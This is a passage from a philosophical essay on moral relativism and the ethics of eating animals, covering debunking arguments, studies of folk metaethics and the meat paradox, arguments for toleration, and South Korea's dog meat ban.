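Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, is willing to give up the claim that distant communities disagree about morality, but denies that this leads to relativism. He starts from the conviction that torturing or killing a pig just for pleasure is wrong, whatever anybody thinks. If thousands of communities had conflicting moral beliefs, at most one could be right, and nobody would have much reason to think it was theirs. Dogramaci compares this to a lottery. But communities hold conflicting beliefs only if they share moral concepts, and whether they do depends on how words and thoughts get their content.

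According to one influential theory, people's beliefs have, within limits, whatever content makes most of them true. If villagers say "dax" whenever they see a goat, "dax" probably means "goat", since otherwise they would be wrong nearly every time. Dogramaci argues that Harman and Street tacitly rely on this theory. They look for an interpretation that makes most of people's moral judgements true, and conclude that the judgements must be relative to a moral framework or to a person's values.

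Dogramaci points out another way to make everyone mostly right. Each community could have its own moral concept, and each concept could apply to acts absolutely. The Aztecs had true beliefs about avocados and the ancient Egyptians about olives, but nobody concludes that truths about fruit are relative. Similarly, the shopkeeper's word "wrong" might pick out a class of acts that includes eating lamb, while the farmer's picks out a different class. Her word doesn't refer to anybody's standards, so she can truly say that the farmer acts wrongly and would still act wrongly if everyone approved. An agent relativist, who judges the farmer by the farmer's own standards, can't say this.

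This is a good reply to Harman and Street, because it shows that a theory of content can make both sides right without making morality relative. It helps the shopkeeper less, because the farmer can agree that he does what she calls "wrong" and still ask why he should live by her concept rather than his own. Dogramaci thinks there is no deeper fact about which concepts are right, since anyone who asks has to use some concept of "right". Many people who dislike relativism will find this answer hardly more comforting than relativism.

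A problem also arises within a single community. Dogramaci says that a community's moral concept correctly applies to whatever its members typically apply it to. He adds that a "stubborn anti-vegan" in his own community can't become right just by using a moral word differently. But most Americans typically call eating pork permissible, which seems to make the anti-vegan right. Dogramaci could reply that Americans also condemn hurting animals for fun, and that their concept has to fit this judgement too. Someone would then have to work out which of the community's judgements matter most to the concept's meaning, much as a reformer has to work out what her society's code implies.

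Dogramaci also considers a rival theory, on which people's beliefs have whatever content makes those people most rational. Robbie Williams argues that, on this theory, people with very different moral views can share the concept of wrongness and really disagree. His example is a woman who thinks carefully about many cases, adopts a mistaken moral theory and derives her verdicts from it. Dogramaci doubts that such a person would be rational and thinks that few people are like her. Most people who look at a pork chop and think it is fine to eat probably don't consult a theory first, but Regan and Carruthers did derive their verdicts about animals from theories. If Williams is right about the woman in his example, these two philosophers really disagreed, even if many ordinary people who argue about eating animals don't.

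### What ordinary people think they are claiming

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people are objectivists. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, tested this with 26 statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. They then told the students that somebody else strongly disagreed with them about five of the statements, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or possibly neither was. Goodwin and Darley combined the answers into a score from 1 (least objectivist) to 3 (most objectivist). The students scored 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for morality, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste.

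In the second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer about whether each statement was true. The table gives the results for some of the statements.

| Statement | Average agreement (1 to 6) | Said there could be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad | 5.29 | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 5.62 | 79% |
| Giving a lot to charity anonymously is good | 5.43 | 51% |
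| Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown | 4.96 | 25% |
| Abortion in the first three months is permissible | 4.03 | 22% |
| Helping a terminally ill friend to die is permissible | 4.38 | 17% |

The students were slightly more willing to accept that there could be a correct answer about Shakespeare than about abortion. The high scores for morality need careful interpretation, because when Goodwin and Darley told students about a disagreement, the moral statement was usually about robbing a bank or cheating on a lifeguard exam. According to the philosopher James Beebe, Goodwin and Darley later found that people are more objectivist about a moral statement when they think others agree with it.

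None of the 26 statements is about animals. If the same pattern holds for judgements about animals, most people would say that someone who approves of burning cats is mistaken, but fewer would say so about someone who approves of eating pork, because they know that many people do. Haidt and colleagues did describe a country where people often eat their dead dogs, but they asked whether the custom is bad there too. Goodwin and Darley point out that this is different from asking whether a moral judgement is objective, because someone can apply a standard to everybody without thinking that it is objectively true.

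Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that people give objectivist answers because they imagine both parties to a disagreement as members of their own culture. Their 2011 paper, *Folk Moral Relativism*, reports six studies of students. In the first, 223 students in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and somebody else thinks it is permissible. The students rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that at least one of the two people who disagree must be wrong. The average was 5.4 when the other person was a fellow student, 4.4 when he belonged to an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, and 3.2 when he was an alien whose main goal was to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

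Students in Singapore and students in South Carolina who considered all three cases side by side showed a similar pattern. In another study, the killer was either American or Algerian. His nationality made little difference overall, but it still mattered who was judging him. The students' answers therefore resembled appraiser relativism more than agent relativism. They were not relativists about everything. The average rating was 5.5 when a tribesman thought that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, compared with 3.3 when he saw nothing wrong with robbing a charity or breaking an important promise.

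Students who deny that one side must be wrong aren't necessarily relativists. They might suspect that an alien who cares only about pentagons doesn't understand what killing a child involves, or means something else by "permissible". The second suspicion fits Dogramaci's theory as well as it fits relativism. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) changed the design, partly by varying whether the alien could understand the harmful action, and again found high rates of objectivism. Their later experiments linked objectivist answers to whether people saw the harm as unjust. If that is right, a vegetarian who sees slaughter as unjust might give objectivist answers about it, while her neighbours, who don't, might give relativist ones.

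Sodoma notes that the average answer for the Amazonian tribesman was close to the middle of the scale, and takes this to support her view that such disagreements sometimes involve a mistake and sometimes don't. But individual answers varied widely, so the average could equally come from some students who were sure that somebody was wrong and others who were sure that nobody had to be wrong. She also mentions that Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, in a review of this research, worried that people may have a view about a particular disagreement but none about whether morality is objective. According to Sodoma, the research seems to show that ordinary people are pluralists, who treat some moral questions as more objective than others.

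Most of the participants in these experiments were students, so the results probably understate how objectivist people in general are. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports two studies in which younger people treated moral statements as less objective than older people did. What people think they are claiming is evidence about what their words mean, not about whether eating animals is wrong. If most people were objectivists, an error theorist could accept the finding and say that they are mistaken.

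### When a preference becomes a moral matter

The same person can also mean different things by "I don't eat meat" at different times. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls it "moralisation" when something morally neutral becomes a moral matter. In "Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian" (1997), Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess compared people who avoided meat for their health with those who avoided it for moral reasons. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided more kinds of animal food. The researchers had also expected them to like meat less, but the two groups liked it about equally. So a moral objection to meat seems to be more than a strong distaste for it.

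In "Understanding the Process of Moralization" (2019), Matthew Feinberg and colleagues followed people over time to see how individuals change, which comparing two groups can't show. Some were students taking a university course that covered the suffering of farm animals, and others watched videos on the subject in a shorter course. People were more likely to start seeing meat as a moral issue if thinking about it made them feel emotions such as guilt or disgust, or if they connected it with a moral principle they already held.

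Suppose a woman gives up pork to lower her cholesterol, and her husband goes on eating it. They differ about pork much as they might differ about licorice. A year later she learns how farmers keep pigs and decides that nobody should eat pork. She now disagrees with her husband, although both still eat the same meals as before. She also disagrees with her earlier self, who saw nothing wrong with eating pork. Plunkett and Sundell think any good account of disagreement should allow for disagreement with one's past self, and give the example of President Obama, who came to disagree with his past self about gay marriage.

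A woman who comes to believe that eating pigs is wrong will probably say that she used to be mistaken, just as a man might who gave up pork after learning that pigs can feel. An individual relativist can easily agree that the woman was mistaken if she already hated cruelty and has only now connected it with pigs. It is harder for the relativist to agree if guilt or disgust gave her a new standard.

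## Whether judgements about animals can be explained away

A woman who learns how farmers keep pigs and decides that nobody should eat pork may wonder whether she discovered something about eating pigs or only acquired a feeling about it. If what caused her belief had no connection with its truth, she seems to have no good reason to hold it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Richard Joyce illustrates it with an imaginary pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that he has taken the pill should stop trusting the belief until he has checked a history book, even though the belief is true. Debunking arguments challenge the justification for a belief but cannot show that the belief is false.

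### The burning cat

In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman asks whether people can test moral beliefs against the world as scientists test theories. In the example that Engel borrowed, a woman rounds a corner, finds hoodlums setting a cat alight with gasoline, and sees at once that this is wrong. Harman compares her with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks "There goes a proton." Both rely on earlier beliefs. The woman has to know about cats and gasoline to see a burning cat, and the physicist has to know some physics to see more than a streak.

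Harman thinks the two cases differ in what explains the judgement. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail he saw. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. To explain the woman's thought, we have to suppose that there was a burning cat and that she has certain moral feelings, perhaps because of how her parents raised her. Adding that burning the cat really was wrong doesn't seem to help explain her thought. Even if the hoodlums did it "because it is wrong", Harman thinks their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did.

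Harman doesn't immediately conclude that there are no moral facts. People can have evidence for claims about the average American, even though those claims never explain what anyone observes about a particular American. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they see. He thinks moral principles lack even this indirect support.

Pomona College's lecture notes *Reply to Harman* (2022) summarise Nicholas Sturgeon's reply in "Moral Explanations" (1985). Sturgeon takes Harman to mean that the woman would have thought the act wrong even if it hadn't been. He objects that the act was wrong because it was gratuitously cruel, so for it not to be wrong, the hoodlums would have had to do something different, such as petting the cat, and then she would not have condemned them. He adds that people often explain events by citing moral facts, as when they say that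 a midshipman named Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of travellers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, failed because he was "no damned good". A critic could say that his vanity and indecision explain the failure and that his badness adds nothing. Sturgeon answers that Woodworth's badness consisted in those traits, much as water consists of H2O.

Harman replied in "Moral Explanations of Natural Facts" (1986) that even someone who thinks wrongness has no effects can accept Sturgeon's claim about the cat. If gratuitous cruelty is always wrong, the act could have been innocent only if it had not been cruel, and the woman would then have judged it differently. But the cruelty alone might still explain her judgement, and Harman asked how the wrongness could contribute anything.

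If wrongness in this case just is cruelty, as Sturgeon's comparison with water suggests, then the wrongness explains whatever the cruelty explains. But Sturgeon then has to show how people find out which natural facts are the moral ones, which is difficult, according to Pomona College's notes. His test also can't settle a real dispute about animals. Suppose a farmer kills a pig painlessly. A vegetarian condemns him, and would not have done so if he had let the pig live. If killing the pig was wrong, her judgement varies with the moral facts, as Sturgeon requires. The farmer's neighbour sees nothing wrong in killing the pig or in letting it live, and if killing pigs is permissible, his judgement meets Sturgeon's requirement too.

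### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Harman's explanation goes back only to the woman's upbringing, but Street's goes back to natural selection. A creature that saw the danger of an act as a reason to do it would run off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would destroy its own young. The values people hold almost everywhere seem to be the ones that helped their ancestors reproduce. People think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Chimpanzees seem to feel something similar when another chimpanzee has groomed them or shared food.

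Street thinks selection gave people simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, rather than finished moral judgements. Culture and reflection then built on these tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might sometimes feel that a situation called for killing another male's offspring, and women might not hold it against them. She admits that the details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she describes.

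Street's dilemma is for realists, who have to explain how natural selection's influence on people's values is related to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they say there is no relation, then people's values could match the moral truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist may object that people can correct their values by reasoning. Street replies that people can assess one value only by relying on others, and if selection distorted them all, they have no undistorted values to reason from.

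Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs, a comparison Street quotes from Parfit. She treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who felt they should help those who had helped them got more help in return, whether or not the feeling was correct. Like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, the feeling connected a situation with a useful response. Moral truths add nothing to this explanation. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the realists' hypothesis fail. Even so, the hypothesis looks especially unpromising for moral truths about animals. Grasping that a deer's pain matters would not have led a hunter to have more children, and might have led to fewer.

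Street's own theory avoids the dilemma because it makes value depend on what people value, so there is no coincidence to explain. Realists have tried to avoid it by explaining the coincidence. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers both the case where a moral claim is true and the case where it is false. If pain is bad, evolution led people to a true belief without being sensitive to the truth, since it made them think pain is bad because pain usually accompanies injury. If pain isn't bad, people are badly mistaken, but they would be mistaken however they came to believe it.

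This shows that realism and evolution are compatible, but it gives no independent reason to think that pain is bad. Its defenders reply that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on eyesight. That is a reasonable defence against general scepticism, but it helps little in an argument about pigs, because a diner can reason the same way. She can start from her conviction that human pain matters more than a pig's, note that evolution made people favour their own kind, and conclude that evolution happened to lead them to the truth. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, likewise thinks that realists can escape both sides of Street's dilemma but must still explain how anyone knows moral truths.

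### Whether impartial concern survives

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use Street's argument for their own purposes. They accept that evolution undermines many common moral beliefs, such as the belief that incest between consenting adult siblings is always wrong. But they think that universal benevolence, Sidgwick's principle of giving everyone's good equal weight, survives.

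Evolution would lead people to care about themselves, their relatives, and those they could cooperate with in small groups. It would not favour sacrifices for strangers, which usually reduce a person's chances of leaving descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think that people accept the principle because they can reason. Reasoning helped their ancestors solve practical problems, and creatures who can reason may inevitably recognise some truths that don't help them survive.

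The principle doesn't mention animals. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) explain that it requires concern for members of other species only if anything can be good for them. Applying it to pigs requires the further claim that pleasure is good and pain is bad, whoever feels them. The philosopher Mariko Nakano-Okuno had suggested that she might include dogs and cats but leave out pigs, because she could not imagine what it is like to be a pig. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that there are no scientific grounds for thinking that pigs feel less than dogs do.

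In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses Singer and de Lazari-Radek's title, Crisp (2025) doubts that evolutionary debunking undermines egoism more than benevolence. Egoism is the view that each person's only reason is to promote their own good. Crisp would expect evolution to produce concern for relatives with some bias towards oneself, which is neither egoism nor benevolence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had already answered that looking after oneself nearly always helps one's genes survive and helping strangers seldom does, though they call their argument "persuasive but not decisive". Crisp still thinks egoism can resist debunking as well as benevolence can, but he has become more doubtful about self-interest for other reasons. He finds it easier to see how being wholly unselfish could be rational than how wasting something good for no reason could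 be.

Benevolence may also have an evolutionary explanation that de Lazari-Radek and Singer overlook. *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (Andes, 2019) argues that benevolence is open to debunking too. Darwin thought that kindness to animals arises incidentally, as people's sympathies grow more tender and spread until they reach all sentient beings. If feelings that evolved for the care of babies now extend to puppies and piglets, selection indirectly explains our tenderness towards these animals. Singer could fairly reply that sympathy explains this tenderness much better than it explains the belief that a rat's pain counts as much as an equal pain of one's own, since hardly anyone feels that it does. But that belief might come from a sense of fairness that evolved among people who had to share food and that philosophers have since applied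 more widely.

Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) raises a more damaging objection. People cannot apply the principle of universal benevolence until they know what is good for anyone, and the belief that pain is bad is about the easiest to explain by evolution, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that parents owe more to their own children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. The conceptions of a good life that would survive are peculiar ones, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. Pigs are capable of neither, so the principle would give people no reason to care what happens to them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could insist that the badness of pain is evident to reason whatever the belief's evolutionary history, but parents can say the same about their duties to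 their children.

In their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered that the belief that pain is bad gave nobody an advantage, because the way pain feels already makes people avoid it. However, people might hold the belief only because they hate pain, and evolution could explain the hatred. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, suggests that perhaps creatures hated pain from the beginning because it is bad, and evolution then favoured those in whom injury happened to cause it. He argues that any feeling would have worked if creatures only had to hate it, whereas pain seems to merit hatred. This is ingenious but very hard to test, and a feeling that creatures had evolved to hate would probably also seem to merit hatred.

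Another reply is to keep benevolence as an objective principle but let each creature's good depend on its own attitudes. Pain is then bad for a pig because the pig hates it, and learning why pigs evolved to hate pain is no reason to doubt that they hate it. This answers Kahane's argument about pain better than Bramble's reply does, but only for utilitarians who accept that account of a creature's good. They would still have to defend the principle that everyone's good counts equally.

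### Beef, nuts and the minds of cows

People who defend eating meat also have beliefs with suspicious origins. Most meat-eaters think it is wrong to hurt animals needlessly, yet buy food whose production hurts them. Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues (2021) describe this "meat paradox" as a form of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. People can relieve this discomfort by giving up meat or by lowering their opinion of the animals.

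In a 2010 experiment, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave 108 people dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked which animals deserved moral concern and what they thought of a cow. Those who ate beef thought fewer animals deserved concern and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef had only an indirect effect on their views about whether the cow could suffer.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this with three studies in 2012. In the first, 71 people rated 32 animals and attributed less mind to the ones they considered edible. That could mean that people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, so the researchers next showed 66 meat-eaters pictures of a cow and a sheep, with one captioned as grazing in a paddock and the other as bound for slaughter. The meat-eaters attributed less mind to the animal bound for slaughter. In the third study, 128 people wrote about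 how meat is produced while expecting to taste either meat or fruit afterwards. Those expecting meat lowered their estimate of a food animal's mental abilities.

What a person is about to eat is no evidence of what a cow can feel, so anyone whose opinion of cows changes before a meal should distrust the change. The experiments were fairly small, though, and measured opinions only for a few minutes. Dissonance also may not be the right explanation. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported repeating a classic dissonance experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who freely agreed to write an essay against their own views were expected to change their views more than people who had little choice, but they did not. This doesn't refute the findings about meat, which might have another cause. For example, eating beef could just make people think of a cow as food.

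### Jaquet's case against human superiority

Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, turns this research into an argument about ethics:

1. People believe that human interests matter much more than similar animal interests because the belief relieves their discomfort about eating meat.
2. Relieving discomfort is not a way of finding out moral truths.
3. Therefore, the belief is unjustified.

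The earlier studies were mostly about animals' minds, so Jaquet and Florian Cova ran three online experiments on the belief that humans matter more than animals. Participants said how often they ate meat, read a short text, and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One was "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals." In the third experiment, some participants read an ethical argument for vegetarianism and others read about its health benefits. In all three, meat-eaters who had read about ethics or animal suffering favoured humans more strongly than those who had not. Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, put typical scores at 3.8 to 4.2 for meat-eaters who had read these texts and 3.6 to 3.8 for those who had not. The 81 vegetarians averaged around 2.

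Hill and Bertrand think the results show only that dissonance strengthens a belief people already have. They imagine a similar study in the United States before the Civil War. Slave owners who read moral arguments against slavery might have agreed more strongly with racist statements. But this would not show that discomfort about owning slaves was the main source of their racism, since many people who owned no slaves were also racist. Likewise, most people who would never eat a dog still think dogs matter less than humans.

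Jaquet anticipated part of this. He argues that the meat-eaters who read about health were already uncomfortable, and that the ethical texts increased the discomfort. He also cites a study by Jared Piazza and Loughnan in which people who learned that tapirs are intelligent gave them higher moral standing, but people who learned the same about pigs did not change their view. This is good evidence that appetite biases people's judgements about particular animals.

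This evidence doesn't establish that appetite is the main reason people put humans first. Reading the ethical texts moved the average by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Among about 1,500 meat-eaters, the correlation between how often they ate meat and how strongly they favoured humans was 0.17, so differences in meat-eating account for about 3 per cent of the variance in that attitude. Vegetarians' low scores are ambiguous, because people who already doubt that humans matter more than animals are more likely to give up meat.

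Hill and Bertrand say that Jaquet's argument is incomplete unless he shows that whatever else produces the belief is also unreliable. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet proposes one candidate, people's tendency to favour members of their own group, which could explain why they rank humans above dogs. In six studies with 2,217 participants, published in 2022, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that most people put humans first even when the animals had equal or greater mental abilities. Many also thought that members of any species should favour their own kind, as one would expect if group loyalty explains the preference.

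Jaquet's argument would not have troubled Bernard Williams, who defended favouring humans as a loyalty and never claimed that it reflected a truth about the universe. The argument works better against someone who says that humans objectively matter more. Even then, it is hard to keep it from also applying to parents' belief that they should put their own children first. That belief also comes from a tendency to favour those close to them, and few people would give it up on learning that.

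### What children think

If evolution gave people a fixed preference for their own species, we might expect it to appear early. Matti Wilks and colleagues, including Kahane, tested this in two studies published in 2021, which asked a total of 622 adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when they could not save everyone. Nearly all the adults saved one human rather than ten dogs or ten pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most of them saved ten pigs rather than one human.

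Luke McGuire and colleagues compared 479 people in three age groups in 2022. Children aged 9 to 11 drew less of a moral distinction between species than people aged 18 to 21 or 29 to 59 did. The children were also less likely to classify farm animals as food, thought people should treat farm animals better, and found eating meat less acceptable.

These results suggest that people learn much of their strong preference for humans, and learn it fairly late. This counts against the preference being simply innate, though group loyalty might still explain it if children only gradually come to see pigs as outsiders. The results also fit the idea that people come to rank animals lower as they find out what they have been eating. In a 2021 study of 176 American children aged four to seven, Erin Hahn and colleagues found that most thought it was not OK to eat cows or pigs, and that about four in ten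 thought bacon came from a plant, which would leave them no reason to justify eating it. But all three teams compared children with adults or asked children once, and none followed the same children as they grew up.

The children's answers are not right just because they come first, since people learn some truths late, such as that whales are not fish. A defender of human priority can say that adults understand better than a six-year-old what a person loses by dying, and how many others depend on that person. Given the studies, adults need to offer such a reason, because they cannot claim that everyone finds human superiority obvious from the start.

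### Whether only one side loses

If a moral belief is unjustified whenever evolution or upbringing fully explains it, no side in the dispute about animals gains an advantage. Upbringing explains the woman's horror at the burning cat as well as it explains her neighbours' enjoyment of pork. Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily as the belief that humans come first. Such explanations are less of a problem for relativists, who already think that moral standards come from people and their societies. For the same reason, relativists can't use the explanations to show that either standard is mistaken.

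A debunking argument can undermine some judgements without undermining all of them when both sides agree that a particular influence distorts judgement. Vegetarians and meat-eaters agree that hunger is no guide to whether a pig feels pain. If a man doubts pigs' suffering mainly when he wants bacon, he should therefore discount his doubt. He can accept this without believing in objective moral truths, because the doubt may lead him to misapply his own standards. The evidence for this kind of bias is good enough to weaken many everyday excuses for eating meat.

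Vegetarians may also be biased. Hill and Bertrand suggest that people who have put effort into helping animals may exaggerate how much animals matter so that they can feel their effort was worthwhile. Nobody has shown that this bias is as strong as the meat-eater's, and there are far more meat-eaters, but a vegetarian who uses debunking arguments should test her own beliefs in the same way.

Jaquet wants to show that species should count for nothing. He thinks that most people hold two conflicting beliefs, that humans matter more than animals and that merely biological differences such as skin colour don't matter morally. If the first is unjustified, he can keep the second and reject the first. But the second belief has a history too. Most people learned it from arguments about race and sex, which concerned only humans, and they may never have meant it to cover animals. The experiments also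 don't affect arguments for human priority that don't rest on intuition, such as Carruthers's contractualist argument. Someone who discounts every belief her appetite might have influenced can still find that argument convincing, and a vegetarian who disagrees would have to show where it goes wrong.

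## Judging another culture's treatment of animals

The campaigner in Delhi might check her belief about dogs for every bias she can think of and still be sure that the butcher in Kohima did wrong. She then has to decide whether to act. She could argue with him, boycott his shop, lobby for a ban or try to stop the lorries that bring in the dogs. A relativist can consistently support such interference and an objectivist can consistently oppose it, though many people assume otherwise.

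### Calves, pork and toleration

If the campaigner is a relativist, her own code may still require her to stop the lorries. She could claim that tolerance is the one moral truth that holds for everybody, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she would have to show that this exception is not just ad hoc.

Objectivists can have good reasons to leave a practice alone even if they are sure it is wrong. A ban may push people to trade illegally, where nobody inspects what they do. People who resent outside pressure may cling to a custom they were about to drop. Powerful countries have also used their supposed moral superiority as an excuse for conquest, so their citizens have a reason to be careful.

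Two famous arguments for toleration, both by objectivists, use examples about killing or eating animals. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke imagines a man who wants to sacrifice a calf. Locke argues that the magistrate should not stop him, because he may lawfully kill the calf at home for dinner. If disease had thinned the herds, however, the magistrate could forbid everyone to kill calves for any purpose. Locke adds that no church may sacrifice infants, because killing infants is illegal outside church too. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a mainly Muslim country that bans eating pork for everyone. He argues that the majority has no right to do this, however sincere its disgust, because people's personal tastes are their own affair.

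Both arguments depend on the assumption that killing the animal wrongs nobody. If the calf matters morally for its own sake, the fact that people also kill calves for dinner doesn't justify the sacrifice, and both practices need defending. Mill supported laws against cruelty to animals, and thought the reasons for protecting children by law applied just as strongly to animals. Someone who says that other people's food is none of her business is already assuming that killing the animal doesn't wrong it.

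### Justifying interference to the butcher

In *Moral Relativity* (1984), David Wong, a pluralistic relativist who holds that there can be several true moralities, linked relativism to tolerance. His justification principle is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. This principle forbids more if relativism is true, because the campaigner may be able to justify a ban only by appealing to values that have authority for her but not for the butcher. Neither logic nor any fact about dogs would then give him a reason to accept the ban.

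Wong took the principle from Kant, who rejected relativism, so a relativist needs some other reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even then, the argument applies only to people whose society accepts the principle.

A further problem is that the campaigner wants to interfere with the butcher, but the butcher interferes far more drastically with the dog. If he were beating a slave, the principle would count against him too, because he could not justify the beating to the slave. But a dog can't consider a justification, and the principle covers only interference with people, so it doesn't protect the dog. We could imagine a trustee who cares only about the dog and demands justifications on its behalf, and the butcher probably couldn't satisfy that trustee. But he and the campaigner disagree partly about whether anyone owes a dog that much. The principle therefore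 supports tolerating the dog meat trade only if we assume that nobody has to justify the killing to such a trustee.

Wong later argued that every adequate morality must include accommodation, his term for a commitment to peaceful relationships with people we disagree with, which includes learning from them and compromising. His argument depends on the universal limits in his theory, such as the need for cooperation, not on its relativist part. Compromise can help animals, for instance if a farmer and his critics agree on larger cages. But the animals may still be killed under a compromise that requires people to give up only money or principles.

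### Romans and neighbours

Bernard Williams's relativism of distance limits which ways of life we should judge. He distinguished real confrontations, in which we could adopt the other outlook without losing our grip on reality, from notional ones, in which we could not. Nobody today could live as a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust. The same would apply to the outlook of a Roman who watched men kill bears in an arena.

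A vegetarian could move to Seoul, marry into a family that serves dog meat and share most of that family's outlook, so the two outlooks are in what Williams calls a real confrontation. He thought that confrontations between cultures today are generally real, so his relativism rarely rules out judging the practices that people now argue about.

Even in the Roman case, it isn't obvious that being unable to adopt an outlook should stop us from calling it unjust. A person might agree with Williams about the spectator and still think that what happened to the bear was terrible. That judgement is about the bear, so she can make it without knowing how to live as a Roman.

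### Whether relativists are more tolerant

Accepting relativism might make people more tolerant even if it gives them no good reason to be. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2012) found that people who saw a moral belief as objective were less open to disagreement about it and thought worse of the character of someone who disagreed. Lauren Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019) developed separate questionnaires for relativism and tolerance. People who scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, though the two were distinct.

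Correlations like these don't show that relativism causes tolerance, since easy-going people may find relativism attractive. An experiment by Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak (2013) suggests that relativism could also make people more willing to cheat. Participants who had read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation were more likely to cheat in a raffle than those who had read an argument that the practice is wrong everywhere.

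Jesse Prinz thinks that if relativism makes people more tolerant, that counts in its favour. This assumes tolerance is good, which is doubtful when it harms someone else. The studies measured how people respond to those who disagree with them. A person who became more tolerant of the butcher might get along better with him but do less to help the dog.

### Dog meat in South Korea

South Korea is the only country with industrial-scale dog farms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). *Legal Study on Dog Meat Ban Act and Its Challenges* (Sung, 2024) describes how attitudes there changed. Until about forty years ago, people kept dogs as livestock, often unnamed and tied up in the yard. Before the 1988 Olympics, the government banned dog meat in Seoul because it feared foreign criticism, but restaurants serving it were busy again soon afterwards. From the 1980s, more Koreans began to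 keep dogs as pets. By the end of 2022, about a quarter of households had a pet, usually a dog.

In January 2024 the National Assembly voted to ban breeding, killing and selling dogs for food. The ban takes full effect on 7 February 2027, after a three-year transition period. Ko (2026), in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*, reports that 198 of the 1,537 registered farms were still open on 21 September 2026. The number of dogs on farms had fallen from 468,000 to about 7,600.

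蕃新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Korean government data, says that the dog-meat farms that had closed had roughly 394,000 registered dogs, and that farmers sold about 97 per cent of them for slaughter or to traders. People adopted 623. The government pays farmers more if they close early, but it can't seize the dogs, because Korean law treats them as property. The ban therefore mainly benefits dogs that farmers would otherwise have bred.

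Most Koreans support the dog meat ban. Reuters' *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 people, taken just before the law passed, in which more than 80 per cent supported it. ABC News' *South Korea sets a compensation plan for dog meat farmers* reports that about one in three people oppose it. The Korea Times' *Dog meat sellers file petition with top court over trade ban* (2024) reports that in March 2024 dog meat sellers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the law. Their association had long argued that a ban would violate their business and property rights.

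Cultural relativists can endorse the ban if Korean standards now forbid eating dog. But, as with bull-baiting, they must also say that the same killing was acceptable while the older code allowed it. Not all Koreans share the new standards. Yoo Jin-sam, a 69-year-old customer, told Reuters that he loves dogs very much but would like to be able to eat them again.

Defenders of dog meat often appeal to a people's right to keep its own food customs, as the sociologists Minjoo Oh and Jeffrey Jackson described in a 2011 paper. Relativism is a poor basis for this right, because the people who claim it want foreigners to respect it whatever the foreigners' own standards are. The right might still exist objectively. But the philosopher Ronald Sandler, in *Food Ethics* (2015), distinguishes explaining a custom from justifying it. The belief that dog stew restores strength in summer explains why people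 order it, but does not show that anyone should kill a dog for it.

Customs can still be valuable to the people who keep them. Some of the restaurant customers are in their eighties and nineties and travel a long way for the stew. Lee Kang-chun, who has sold it for 37 years, thinks it is right to end the trade but says that turning these customers away nearly brings him to tears. Whether their loss justifies killing dogs depends partly on whether something else would serve them equally well. Another customer, 71-year-old Kim Jin-suk, said, "I can just eat something else."

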